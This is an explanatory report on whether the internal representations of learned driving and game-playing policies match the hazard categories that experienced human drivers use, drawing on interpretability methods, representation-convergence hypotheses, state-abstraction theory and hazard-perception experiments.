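# Whether learned representations match the categories skilled humans use for the same task

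## The question, the terms and an example with four road clips

A control policy is a system that maps observations to actions, such as camera images to steering and braking, or a chess position to a move. When engineers train a neural network to be a control policy, it forms internal features that nobody chose. People who are good at the same task also sort its situations into categories, some of which psychologists have measured in experiments. This report is about whether a policy that drives or plays well uses the same categories as skilled drivers or players. Driving is the main case, because its expert categories are well studied and researchers are now examining the internal features of driving policies. Chess and Go are the second.

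Cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers all make comparisons of this kind, under various names. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) use "representational alignment" for the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. They warn that closer agreement with people does not always bring better performance or more human-like behaviour. In one study they cite, models very like people and models very unlike people both learned well from a handful of examples, while the models in between needed more.

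### Policies, features and categories

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, define a driving policy. The policy takes a camera image, the car's speed, a navigation command, and the coordinates of the destination. It outputs values for brake and throttle, each between 0 and 1, and for steering, between −1 and 1.

A system turns input into output through layers of arithmetic, and each layer produces its own numbers. A representation is the pattern of this internal activity for a given input, treated as a list of numbers. The lists are long. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied policies in which an early layer has room for 128 vehicles in a scene and holds 128 numbers for each, or a little over 16,000 in all.

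A feature is a unit or a direction in a representation that varies with some property of the input. A unit is a single number in the list, and a direction is a weighted combination of many numbers. A concept is a property that people can name and label, such as "parked van that could hide a pedestrian". Many features may not correspond to any concept.

An expert category is a grouping of situations that experiments have shown skilled people use. A concept can have a name without meeting this standard. For example, "red car" is a concept, but no one has reason to think that good drivers organise the road around it. Two concepts matter most for driving. A materialised hazard is a danger that is already visible and requires a response, such as a pedestrian stepping out. A potential hazard is a danger that has not appeared but that the surroundings make likely.

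The overseer is the person who monitors, corrects or approves the policy. This may be a safety driver ready to brake, or a test engineer who decides whether a new version goes on the road.

### Training by imitation and by reward

Engineers train driving policies in two main ways. In imitation learning they collect recordings of an expert driving and adjust the network until its actions resemble the expert's. The simplest form is behaviour cloning. If x is what the policy observes, a* is what the expert did and π(x) is what the policy would do, training looks for the policy π that minimises

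average of L(a*, π(x)) over the recordings,

where L is a penalty that grows with the difference between the two actions. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn add a similar penalty for departing from the expert's path over the next few moments.

In this literature, "expert" means whatever produced the recordings. In Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's work, the expert was another program, which had been trained by reward. A policy can therefore copy its expert faithfully without being trained on any human driving.

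In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from rewards instead of copying an expert. It acts, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward after each step. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives progress towards a goal as a typical source of reward and collisions as a typical source of penalty. Reinforcement learning needs far more computation than imitation, but it addresses a weakness of imitation that *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes. A cloned policy that drifts slightly from the expert's behaviour reaches situations that are rare in the recordings, where it makes further errors, and these compound until the car leaves its route or hits something. The same paper finds that imitation is still the more common method and that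 reward is most useful as a supplement. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes how Waymo, which runs a commercial fleet of driverless taxis, has drawn on recorded driving and also trains its system with rewards and penalties in simulation.

The penalty L and a reward for progress both measure what the policy does. Neither has a term for parked vans or otherwise specifies how the policy should sort what it sees.

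### Hand-built classes and learned ones

Designers of older driving systems chose the categories themselves instead of leaving the sorting to training. They split the job into modules for perception, prediction, planning and control, and decided what each module would pass to the next. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, described one such system after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and it used the label to help predict where the object would go. It predicted that a vehicle in a lane would generally follow the lane and that an "other" object would stay put, but it assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk.

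The car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, well away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, then kept changing its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and other. Each time the label changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and it registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the collision.

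People chose those classes, but they were still a poor way to categorize what was on the road. Anybody could read them, though, so the investigators could set out in a table how the system had classified the woman at each moment.

Such coarseness is hard to avoid when people fix the classes in advance. As Kapse notes, an object detector typically passes on a bounding box and a class label but leaves out the surrounding scene, so a van gets the same label in an empty lot as it does outside a school. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov argues that nobody can list variables sufficient for good driving. The article infers that Waymo now describes each object by a vector, a list of numbers whose meanings are learned in training. Some of the numbers might distinguish a fire truck from a tree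 trunk, and others might record how a pedestrian is holding their head.

Systems that learn in this way are usually called "end-to-end". Guan and colleagues apply the term when training optimises the whole path from driving inputs to driving outputs for the final action or planned route. The term describes how engineers train a system and implies little about its structure, so an end-to-end system may still contain recognisable parts. Waymo's, for example, has components that exchange learned vectors and also produce explicit objects, attributes and road elements that engineers can check. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), larger models learn from data what is relevant, where engineers once relied on "brittle human priors". But it is hard to understand how a purely end-to-end system makes decisions, and Waymo has added a separate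 layer that checks each proposed path.

For the named classes, then, an overseer can simply look. It is the learned part that needs the methods described in later sections.

### Four clips

An invented example will make the comparison concrete. It consists of four short road clips.

| Clip | Surroundings | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | Residential street with a parked van | A pedestrian steps out from behind the van |
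| B | The same street and the same van | Nobody appears |
| C | Motorway | A car ahead brakes hard |
| D | Motorway | Nothing; the road is clear |

A person could sort the four clips into two pairs by what happened or by the surroundings. Only clips A and C contain a materialised hazard, so sorting by what happened gives {A,C} and {B,D}. Sorting by the surroundings gives {A,B} and {C,D}.

Sorting the clips by events puts clip B with the empty motorway, but sorting them by surroundings puts it with the clip in which a car nearly hits someone, because in both a van could be hiding a person. Experiments in which drivers sort road scenes suggest that experience makes people more likely to sort by surroundings.

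A driver needs both groupings, the first to know when to brake and the second to choose a sensible speed beforehand. A good policy presumably needs something of each. However, a policy could arrive at {A,B} and {C,D} without representing the idea that vans hide people. Clips A and B share almost every pixel, so a policy that responded only to front gardens and kerbs would pair them too. Ruling that out takes more clips, such as the same street with the van gone, or a country lane with a concealed driveway.

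### Three senses of "match"

Suppose the concept is "parked van that could hide a pedestrian". The claim that a policy's representation matches the expert's could mean any of three things.

It could mean that the concept is readable. Researchers test this by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the frozen representation. If the probe can tell scenes with such a van from scenes without one, the representation contains that information.

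It could mean that the policy groups situations as experts do. The answer then depends on whether the numbers for clip B are closer to those for clip A or to those for clip D.

Or it could mean that the policy uses the concept when it acts. Researchers test this with an intervention, a deliberate change to the policy's internal activity. If they weaken the van feature and the car stops slowing down for vans, the policy was using that feature.

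Some researchers include two of these questions in their definition of "representation". In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) count activity as a representation only to the extent that one can reliably decode the content from it and change the system's behaviour in the expected way by intervening on it. The looser definition given earlier keeps the questions separate, which helps because their answers often differ.

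A probe can find a concept in a model's representations even if the model doesn't use it. The van is in the picture, so the model's internal numbers will probably contain some trace of it whether or not it affects the decision to brake. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites a test of this on language models. Elazar and colleagues removed the information that a probe had found and measured how the model's behaviour changed. The probe's performance was a poor guide to how much the information mattered.

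A policy can also use a concept that barely affects its groupings. Lampinen and colleagues describe a small network that learned to make two yes-or-no judgements about the same input, one based on a simple rule and the other on a complicated one. It made both without error on new examples. Yet in the layer just before the answers, the simple judgement accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance in activity and the complicated one for about 5 per cent, so comparing distances in that layer would have revealed almost nothing except the simple judgement. The network still relied on the feature behind the complicated one. The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), included interventions on such features, and much smaller changes flipped the network's answers on the complicated judgement than on the simple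 one.

In driving, "something is in the way" may be the simple judgement and "someone could be behind that van" the complicated one. A policy could then slow for every parked van and still represent clips B and D as similar.

*Beyond Decodability* (2026), a study of text and speech models, measures how much of a representation a set of named properties explains, whereas an ordinary probe shows only whether a property is present. It does this by running the probe in reverse, reconstructing the representation from those properties.

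In the case of the front gardens and kerbs, the policy groups the clips without using the grouping. It pairs A with B, as an experienced driver might, but drives past the van at full speed. In general, similar groupings are weak evidence that two systems work in similar ways. In some comparisons by Lampinen and colleagues, networks trained only on hard tasks looked more like networks trained on easier tasks than like other networks trained on exactly the same hard tasks.

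A system could even use information that no simple probe could find. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data while it stays encrypted. Nobody expects a driving policy to encrypt its own activity, but the example is a reason to treat a failed probe as weaker evidence than a successful one.

Timing complicates all three, because Jeon and colleagues found that the readable signal for a vehicle about to collide with the policy's own car became strong only in about the last second.

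### Why the grouping matters to an overseer

Something close to clip A happened in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, when a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected the child as soon as the child emerged from behind a tall SUV, and it braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. In the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

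Five days later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) gives its purpose as determining whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. Driving below the speed limit does not settle that question. According to the preliminary facts in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was traveling at 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mph one. A remote assistance agent, who advises driverless cars from a distance, was available in Michigan, but the agent's recorded involvement began after the collision, with a call to 911.

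Most of what an overseer watches resembles clip B, a van with nobody behind it. An uneventful pass gives little evidence of whether the policy treats the street as one where a child might run out or like a clear motorway. If the policy groups situations only by what happens in them, the overseer has reason to doubt that it will slow down before someone appears, and will have to supply that caution. A warning light driven by the policy's own estimate of danger might then come on only when there was already something to brake for.

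## Why training a policy may or may not produce expert categories

Neither the imitation penalty nor the reward refers to parked vans, so if a policy places clip B (the van with nobody behind it) near clip A (the pedestrian stepping out), that grouping must come from the world, the data or the way networks learn. Some researchers expect capable systems of all kinds to arrive at roughly the same categories, because there are few good ways to summarise the world. There are also reasons to expect that a policy will keep only the distinctions that reduce the penalty or increase the reward, in which case it might group clip B with the empty motorway.

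### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, set out one version of the optimistic view in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He starts by observing that most details of a physical system don't affect anything far away. When balls bounce around in a box, chaos soon wipes out all information about where each one began, leaving only the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict the rest of the gearbox.

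The hypothesis is that for most physical systems, a short summary holds everything that matters at a distance, that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, and that many kinds of learning system will find and use roughly the same ones. For example, a van's dents and cargo don't affect a car forty metres away, but its position, size and opacity do. A system that has to predict what happens on the street would therefore benefit from retaining those three properties.

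In 2021 Wentworth described all this as an empirical claim that nobody yet had the tools to test. He and Lorell have since worked on the theory, and their *Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. A "natural latent" is a variable that contains all the information one part of a scene gives about another, and that an observer could recover from several parts separately. Wentworth and Lorell prove the guarantee, but they offer only an intuition that real systems will learn such variables. The intuition applies mainly to systems that must predict some observations from others through a narrow channel.

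A commenter on Wentworth's original post distinguished the claim that abstractions are useful from the claim that they are unique. Only uniqueness would give people and machines the same ones. In reply to another commenter, Wentworth granted that minds need not share every abstraction, since a tribe on a tropical island has no use for the concept of snow. But he claims that natural abstractions are discrete, so two minds that both have a concept very close to snow have the same concept. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute with a single missing category, since a policy might lack "place from which a person could emerge" because it never needed that concept.

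### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different designs, data and training goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compare two networks by finding each item's k nearest neighbours in each network and computing the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike. Using Wikipedia pictures and their captions, they found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more neighbours it shared with a vision model.

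*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* suggests three reasons why different models' representations converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if one exists, and networks tend towards simple solutions. The paper's closest example to human categories is colour. Models that learn which colours occur together, in pictures or in text, arrange colours roughly as people perceive them.

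Huh and colleagues also name limits that matter for driving. Agreement between vision and language models reached only 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and they leave open whether that is high. Their argument covers only systems trained to do many tasks well. Shortcuts "detached from reality" may work better for special-purpose systems, and one of their examples is a car that follows lanes on a highway. City driving involves much more than lane-keeping, but less than a general vision model has to do.

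Much of the later argument has been about measurement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wide layers produce chance resemblances, and deep networks offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best score. Gröger and colleagues estimated chance scores by shuffling the pairing of pictures and captions, then rescaled the real scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this lowered the correlation between overall similarity and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As language ability rose, the models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction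 itself can remove the overall trend, so the wider claim remains open.

Neighbour overlap can also mislead when the set is small. In a set of about a thousand pictures, an item's nearest neighbour may resemble it only loosely, because the set contains nothing closer. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the set to 15 million, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The vision and language models agreed on broad categories but arranged the members of each category differently. In driving, two such models would both separate residential streets from motorways but disagree about which residential streets are alike, and the van matters only at that finer level.

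Some of the resemblance may not come from learning. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models with random weights scored 0.864 on a standard similarity measure, while trained models scored 0.612. The agreement that remained after training was mostly in the layers that process the input, before the layers that determine the answer. These later layers matter most for a control policy.

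Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to a control task in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. They trained networks to predict the next state in five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze or pushing an object, and gave each network a different ready-made vision component. Networks whose vision component was a transformer, the design behind most current language models, generally developed more similar representations over training. The representations of a network with an older convolutional component remained dissimilar to the others. So a shared prediction task can make representations more similar, at least within a family of designs.

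All these comparisons are between models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports that there is no consensus on what the models converge to. Driving policies could come to resemble one another without resembling skilled drivers.

### What a policy has to keep apart

Li and colleagues' networks had to predict what comes next, whereas a policy may only have to choose an action. The theory of state abstraction makes the difference exact. It describes a task as a set of states, the actions available, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and the probability P(s, a, s′) that the next state is s′. An abstraction puts states into groups and treats the members of a group as identical. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, set out five types, which differ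 in what two states s and t must share before they may be merged. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a task described in this way.)

Write Q*(s, a) for the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. Qπ(s, a) is the same quantity when the system follows some policy π afterwards. From strictest to loosest, the rules are:

| What s and t must share | Condition |
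|---|---|
| Rewards and possible futures | R(s, a) = R(t, a), and the same total probability of moving into each group, for every a |
| The value of every action under every policy | Qπ(s, a) = Qπ(t, a) for every a and π |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Q*(s, a) = Q*(t, a) for every a |
| The best action and its value | The same a maximises Q*, and the maximum is equal |
| The best action | The same a maximises Q* |

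*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, a companion paper by Walsh, Li and Littman, restates the main result. Planning over states merged by any of the first four rules yields a policy that is optimal in the original task, but merging by best action alone can yield a worse one.

Clips B and D show why. Suppose the car is about to pass either the van or the same length of clear motorway, and can hold its speed or ease off. Using invented numbers, easing off carries a penalty of 2 units for lost time and always leaves room to stop. If the car holds its speed and someone steps out, the collision carries a penalty of 2,000 units.

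| Scene | Chance that someone steps out | Expected cost of holding speed | Cost of easing off | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, motorway | 0 | 0 | 2 | Hold |
| B, quiet street | 1 in 2,000 | 1 | 2 | Hold |
| B, near a school | 1 in 500 | 4 | 2 | Ease off |

Holding speed is the best action on both the quiet street and the motorway, so a policy that merges the two scenes loses nothing at that moment. Their values differ, with an expected cost of 1 on the street and 0 on the motorway, and every rule but the last keeps them apart. The loss appears one decision earlier. Suppose a junction leads to both roads, and the motorway route takes 0.6 units longer. The true cost is 1 by the street and 0.6 by the motorway. After the merger, both roads lead into the same group, so the extra time is the only difference left and the planner picks the street, which loses 0.4 units per trip.

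Merging is more obviously dangerous near the school. All situations in a group get the same action, so the car would either hold its speed past the school or slow down on every empty motorway. The two clips could be merged under all five rules only if nobody could come out from behind the van, for example because it was flush against a long wall.

*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) lets nearly equivalent states share a group while behaviour stays close to optimal. Scenes easily become nearly equivalent when accidents are rare. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 2 million, the gap between street and motorway shrinks to 0.001 units, which almost any tolerance would cover. Grouping the two then causes a tiny average loss, all of it from collisions.

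Behaviour cloning comes closest to the last rule, but uses the recorded driver's action instead of the best one. Its penalty pushes the policy to separate two scenes only if the driver acted differently in them. The data therefore reflect the category if the driver eases off beside parked vans, but not if the driver reacts only to visible pedestrians. The available actions matter too. A policy that could only brake hard or carry on would group even the van near the school with the motorway.

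These rules give the minimum that a policy must keep, but a network may keep more. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two networks with the same internal layers on the same simulated maze. One learned by DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and the other by PPO, which adjusts the choice of action directly. Both solved the maze. The DQN network gave similar representations to positions with the same role in the maze's structure, such as junctions that mirror each other, while the PPO network gave similar representations to positions with the same best move. Only 5 per cent of the pairs of positions that shared a best move also shared a role, so overlap between the two groupings cannot explain the result. A third method, which gathers experience as PPO does but learns values, produced the DQN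 pattern.

The PPO network also output a value estimate, yet it still organised its activity by action. Adding a value estimate to a driving policy may therefore not be enough to separate clip B from clip D. The structural pattern was weaker in the video game Pong than in the maze, and it may not carry over to street driving, which is very different from navigating a maze.

### Copying from the wrong cue

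A cloned policy can also base its actions on cues that accompany the expert's reasons instead of on the reasons themselves. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine identified cases of this in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues write that such a policy scores well on recorded data but badly once it is in control.

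A common form is the copycat problem, the subject of *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020). A policy that sees the last few frames can infer the driver's previous action and repeat it. If the driver in clip A brakes for three seconds, recorded at ten frames a second, repeating the previous action is right on 29 of the 30 braking frames. It is wrong only on the first, when the pedestrian appears, and that frame barely affects the average penalty. A policy could therefore score very well without representing pedestrians or vans. In a related failure, a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

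De Haan and colleagues' remedy was to train policies under many candidate accounts of what causes what, then choose among them by testing them in the environment. Their evidence that this works came only from fairly simple synthetic settings. Seven years later, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports that each form of the problem has needed either its own fix or the burdensome process of asking the expert for the right action while the policy runs. It calls the whole family "a standing hazard of imitation learning". Researchers disagree about the diagnosis, and some blame cloned policies' drift into unfamiliar situations. Whatever the cause, a low penalty on recordings is poor evidence that a policy has the expert's category. A later section covers what researchers found when they looked for false cues of this kind in trained driving policies.

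### Why people's categories have their own shape

So far the human categories have served as a fixed target, but they too are products of particular pressures. One is limited attention. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people plan with a cut-down version of the scene, which they call a construal. If c is the set of elements a person includes, and U(πc) is how well the resulting plan works in the real scene, then the value of the representation is

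VOR(c) = U(πc) − |c|,

where |c| is the number of elements. Each one has to earn its place by improving the plan.

In the first experiment, 161 people each steered a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles in each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. The formula predicted which ones they had noticed. In a second experiment, 78 people chose which of two obstacles had been in the maze they had just completed. Some obstacles mattered to the plan but were far from the best route, so the experiment could distinguish the effect of relevance from that of closeness. The formula explained people's memory better than any of ten alternatives, including visual prominence.

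With the invented numbers above, leaving the van near the school out of the construal means holding speed, for a value of −4. Including it means easing off, with penalties of 2 for easing off and 1 for the extra element. The value is then −3, so the van belongs in the construal. On the quiet street, including the van doesn't change the plan and lowers the value from −1 to −2. An efficient human planner would leave it out there, as would a policy that merged states by best action. This example differs from a maze, though, because everything in a maze is visible, while a van is dangerous because of what it may hide.

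In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to driving and add habits of attention. They suggest that someone who has driven for years in North Dakota may look for ice by default, while someone from southern California may overlook it. They tested the method on simulated drivers, so it shows how such habits could be inferred from behaviour, but not yet which habits real drivers have. A network with room for 128 vehicles, like those Jeon and colleagues probed, has no comparable penalty for each vehicle it represents.

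Language and teaching also shape human categories. Another commenter on Wentworth's post described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. The navigators and anthropologists crossed the same sea but had trouble explaining their concepts to each other. Some anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, and the navigators struggled with bird's-eye maps.

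Some of the categories drivers use come from the law. The Waymo car in Santa Monica hit the child just past the end of a slower school zone. Children are presumably as likely to run out just past the end of the zone as just before it, so little in the training of a policy that learned only from the physical world would lead it to put a boundary there. A policy that starts from a model trained on captioned pictures might learn such categories anyway, because predicting captions rewards learning the words people use.

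### Predictions that measurement can test

These arguments lead to different expectations about the same policies.

| Test | If the world largely fixes the categories | If training goals and cues decide |
|---|---|---|
| Compare policies trained on actions with policies trained to predict values or future scenes | All come to place clip B nearer to A than to D as they drive better | Those trained on actions do so mainly where the best or recorded action differs |
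| Remove the van but leave the street | The representation changes, and so does the speed if the van called for slowing | Little changes if gardens and kerbs were the cue |
| Add thousands of similar streets | Agreement with experts holds among the streets | Agreement shrinks to telling streets from motorways |

A fair test needs an untrained network and shuffled labels as baselines, since both can produce agreement that doesn't come from learning to drive. It should also include policies that were never trained on captions or other human labels. If only the policies pretrained on captioned images match the experts' categories, the match probably comes from human language.

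The natural abstraction hypothesis also implies that policies should match people better on physical categories, such as a blocked view, than on legal ones, such as the edge of a school zone. Ho and colleagues' account implies that agreement should also depend on the scene. If drivers leave a van out of their plans on a quiet street but include it near a school, a policy that represents every van the same way will agree with them best in scenes where the van ought to change the car's speed.

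## Finding out which categories experienced drivers use

To compare a policy with skilled drivers, we first need to know how those drivers categorize road scenes. Psychologists study this in five main ways: they ask drivers to sort clips into groups, press a button when they notice a hazard, rate how dangerous a scene is, or predict what will happen next, and they record where drivers look. A driver may seem to have a category when tested with one method but not with another.

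### Sorting clips into groups

In free sorting, drivers watch a set of clips and put them into as many groups as they like. The researcher then calculates the share of drivers who put each pair of clips together. If 7 of 10 experienced drivers group clip B (the van with nobody behind it) with clip A (the pedestrian stepping out), and only 2 of 10 group it with clip D (the clear motorway), then most of them see the street with the van as more like a near miss than an empty road. The method is useful because nobody has to name the categories in advance.

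Borowsky, Oron-Gilad and Parmet used it in *Age and skill differences in classifying hazardous traffic scenes* (2009), which reports two similar studies of drivers with different amounts of experience. The drivers watched films of traffic and pressed a button each time they detected a hazard. They then watched the films again and grouped them by how similar the hazardous situations were. In both studies, young, inexperienced drivers tended to group the films by the hazards that actually occurred, while experienced drivers relied more on the traffic environment. Given the four clips, novices would tend to pair A with C, and experienced drivers would tend to pair A with B.

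Films from an earlier experiment show how a set of clips can distinguish sorting by events from sorting by surroundings. *Age, Skill, and Hazard Perception in Driving* (Borowsky, Shinar and Oron-Gilad, 2007) used six films shot in Israel, each 30 to 60 seconds long. In one, set in an urban area, the car ahead brakes to park without signalling. A second film, the control for the first, shows an urban drive with no braking. In a third, set in a residential area, the car ahead brakes because another driver pulls out of a side road. Someone sorting by events would group the first and third films, while someone sorting by surroundings would group the first and second. The drivers did sort the films, but the paper reports only their button presses and eye movements.

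Borowsky and Oron-Gilad added taxi drivers in *Exploring the effects of driving experience on hazard awareness and risk perception* (2013). Newly qualified drivers, experienced drivers and taxi drivers each watched ten short films of real driving and pressed a button whenever they identified a hazardous situation. They then watched eight of the films again and sorted them into as many groups as they liked. They watched the eight a third time and rated how hazardous each was. Taxi drivers were the most sensitive to hidden hazards and newly qualified drivers the least. Newly qualified drivers also relied heavily on hazards that had materialised when they sorted the films.

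The drivers judged risk by both the likelihood of a crash and the severity of its outcome, but the weight they gave to each depended on the task. They rarely considered severity while pressing the button, when they had little time. They considered both when rating the films, but usually made severity their main criterion when sorting.

This makes it harder to interpret how drivers sort the four clips. One driver might put A with B because both streets have a van that could hide someone. Another might make the same two groups because they think hitting a pedestrian is worse than hitting a car. To tell these drivers apart, a researcher would need a clip with the same surroundings but little possible harm, such as one where an empty cardboard box blows out from behind the van.

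The instructions also matter. Borowsky and his co-authors had drivers sort by the similarity of the hazardous situations, and drivers told to sort by how fast they would go might have formed different groups. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, ran a series of experiments with photographs of road scenes that included sorting under different instructions, sorting sets of similar scenes, and labelling what scenes had in common. Sets of similar scenes are especially useful for comparisons with a model, because Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models differ at that finer level.

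A sort also shows only which grouping a driver prefers. A novice who sorts by events may still be able to sort by surroundings when asked. Older research is more critical of novices. According to Borowsky and colleagues, Benda and Hoyos's *Estimating hazards in traffic situations* (1983) found that novices paid attention to unimportant details, and it supports the view that they have difficulty forming a picture of the whole situation. But a pedestrian stepping into the road is an important detail, so sorting by events is weak evidence that novices focus on unimportant ones.

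### Pressing a button and rating danger

A button press shows what a driver notices while the scene is still unfolding. The 2007 experiment included 21 novices aged 17 or 18, who had been licensed for less than three months on average, 19 experienced drivers in their twenties, and 16 drivers aged 65 to 72. While watching films, they pressed a button whenever they recognised a dangerous situation that required preventive action. Four of the films contained a planned hazard, such as a roller-skater entering the road. Everyone responded to these hazards, and all three groups were equally fast when the threat was immediate.

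The groups responded differently to events that did not develop into hazards, most of which involved junctions or pedestrians walking along the kerb. The study compared four such events that came before a planned hazard with five that came after one.

| Group | Share of events responded to, before a planned hazard | After a planned hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10.7% | 9.5% |
| Experienced drivers | 11.8% | 27.4% |
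| Older drivers | 17.2% | 26.3% |

Novices and experienced drivers hardly differed at first. After a real hazard, the experienced and older drivers responded to potential hazards more often than before, but the novices did not. The evidence for this difference was borderline (p ≈ 0.05), and the percentages are based on few presses. After a planned hazard, the 19 experienced drivers pressed about 26 times out of a possible 95, and the 21 novices pressed about 10 times out of a possible 105.

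Even then, the experienced drivers did not respond to almost three-quarters of these events. They may have noticed many of these and decided that none required action, as Ho and colleagues' account of planning would suggest. Either way, we should not expect an experienced driver to react to every parked van.

A press also doesn't show what the driver was reacting to. Raftery and Wundersitz (2026), in *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests*, written for the association of Australian and New Zealand transport agencies, count this among the largest limitations of reaction-time tests. A driver may press at the right moment but in response to a cyclist on the far pavement. Tests can address this by having people click on the other road user, as in the test that *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers' hazard perception* (2025) describes. That works well for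 clip A, but clip B has no other road user, so the driver would have to click on the van and the scoring would have to allow for that.

Scoring windows raise a similar problem. In the official British test, a candidate who presses within a set window scores between 5 points and 1, with earlier presses scoring higher, and a press outside the window scores 0. The window opens when the hazard first becomes identifiable. A driver who pressed on seeing the van in clip A, before any part of the pedestrian was visible, could therefore score 0. Raftery and Wundersitz also raise this concern about early responses, but they add that the studies that checked for it found no effect on their results.

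Danger ratings, in which drivers look at a scene and give it a number or a rank, remove the time pressure. Borowsky and colleagues cite two examples from the 1980s. Bragg and Finn found that novices rated episodes with pedestrians as more hazardous than experienced drivers did, but rated tailgating as less hazardous. Armsby, Boyle and Wright, who had people classify pictures of traffic, found that experienced drivers considered fog more hazardous. A pedestrian is a visible object that a car could hit, whereas tailgating and fog are dangerous because they take away the time or the view a driver would need if something happened. In that way they are more like the parked van.

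Ratings alone can't establish a category, because a foggy motorway and a street outside a school might both get 8 out of 10 for unrelated reasons. They are more useful for checking other evidence. If a driver rates clip B almost as high as clip A, something other than the pedestrian must be contributing to the rating.

### Where drivers look

Gaze is most informative when a driver looks at a place where there is nothing to see yet. In one of the 2007 films, a side road joins from the right. As it came into view, experienced drivers looked on average 1.3 degrees to the right of the centre of the road, older drivers 2.1 degrees, and novices only 0.3 degrees. A second film with a junction gave similar results. Nothing was coming out of the side road, so the more experienced drivers most likely looked further right because they expected that something might.

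The clearest difference in the literature between novice and experienced drivers is how widely they search. Robbins and Chapman (2019), in *How does drivers' visual search change as a function of experience?*, pooled eye-tracking studies that compared novices with drivers who had more than three years' experience. Novices searched a narrower horizontal area, but there was no overall difference in how long the two groups looked at each point, how many points they looked at, or how far up and down they searched.

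Scanning widely on every road is a useful habit, but it doesn't show that a driver distinguishes one kind of road from another. A 1998 experiment by Chapman and Underwood is more relevant, because they found that experienced drivers adapted their scanning to the road while novices tended to scan all types of road in the same way. The experienced drivers' eye movements therefore reflected a grouping of roads by their surroundings.

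Drivers can also look at the same thing and use it differently. In *The development of hazard perception*, Huestegge, Skottke and colleagues (2009) showed 20 experienced and 20 inexperienced drivers 90 photographs of traffic for two seconds each. The drivers pressed a key if they would brake or slow down. The researchers divided each response into the time until the driver first looked at the hazard and the time from that look to the key press. Experienced drivers were faster overall, and the difference came from the second interval. The published statistics imply that experience accounts for about 23 per cent of the variation between drivers in the second interval and about 4 per cent in the first, which is too little to distinguish from chance with 40 people.

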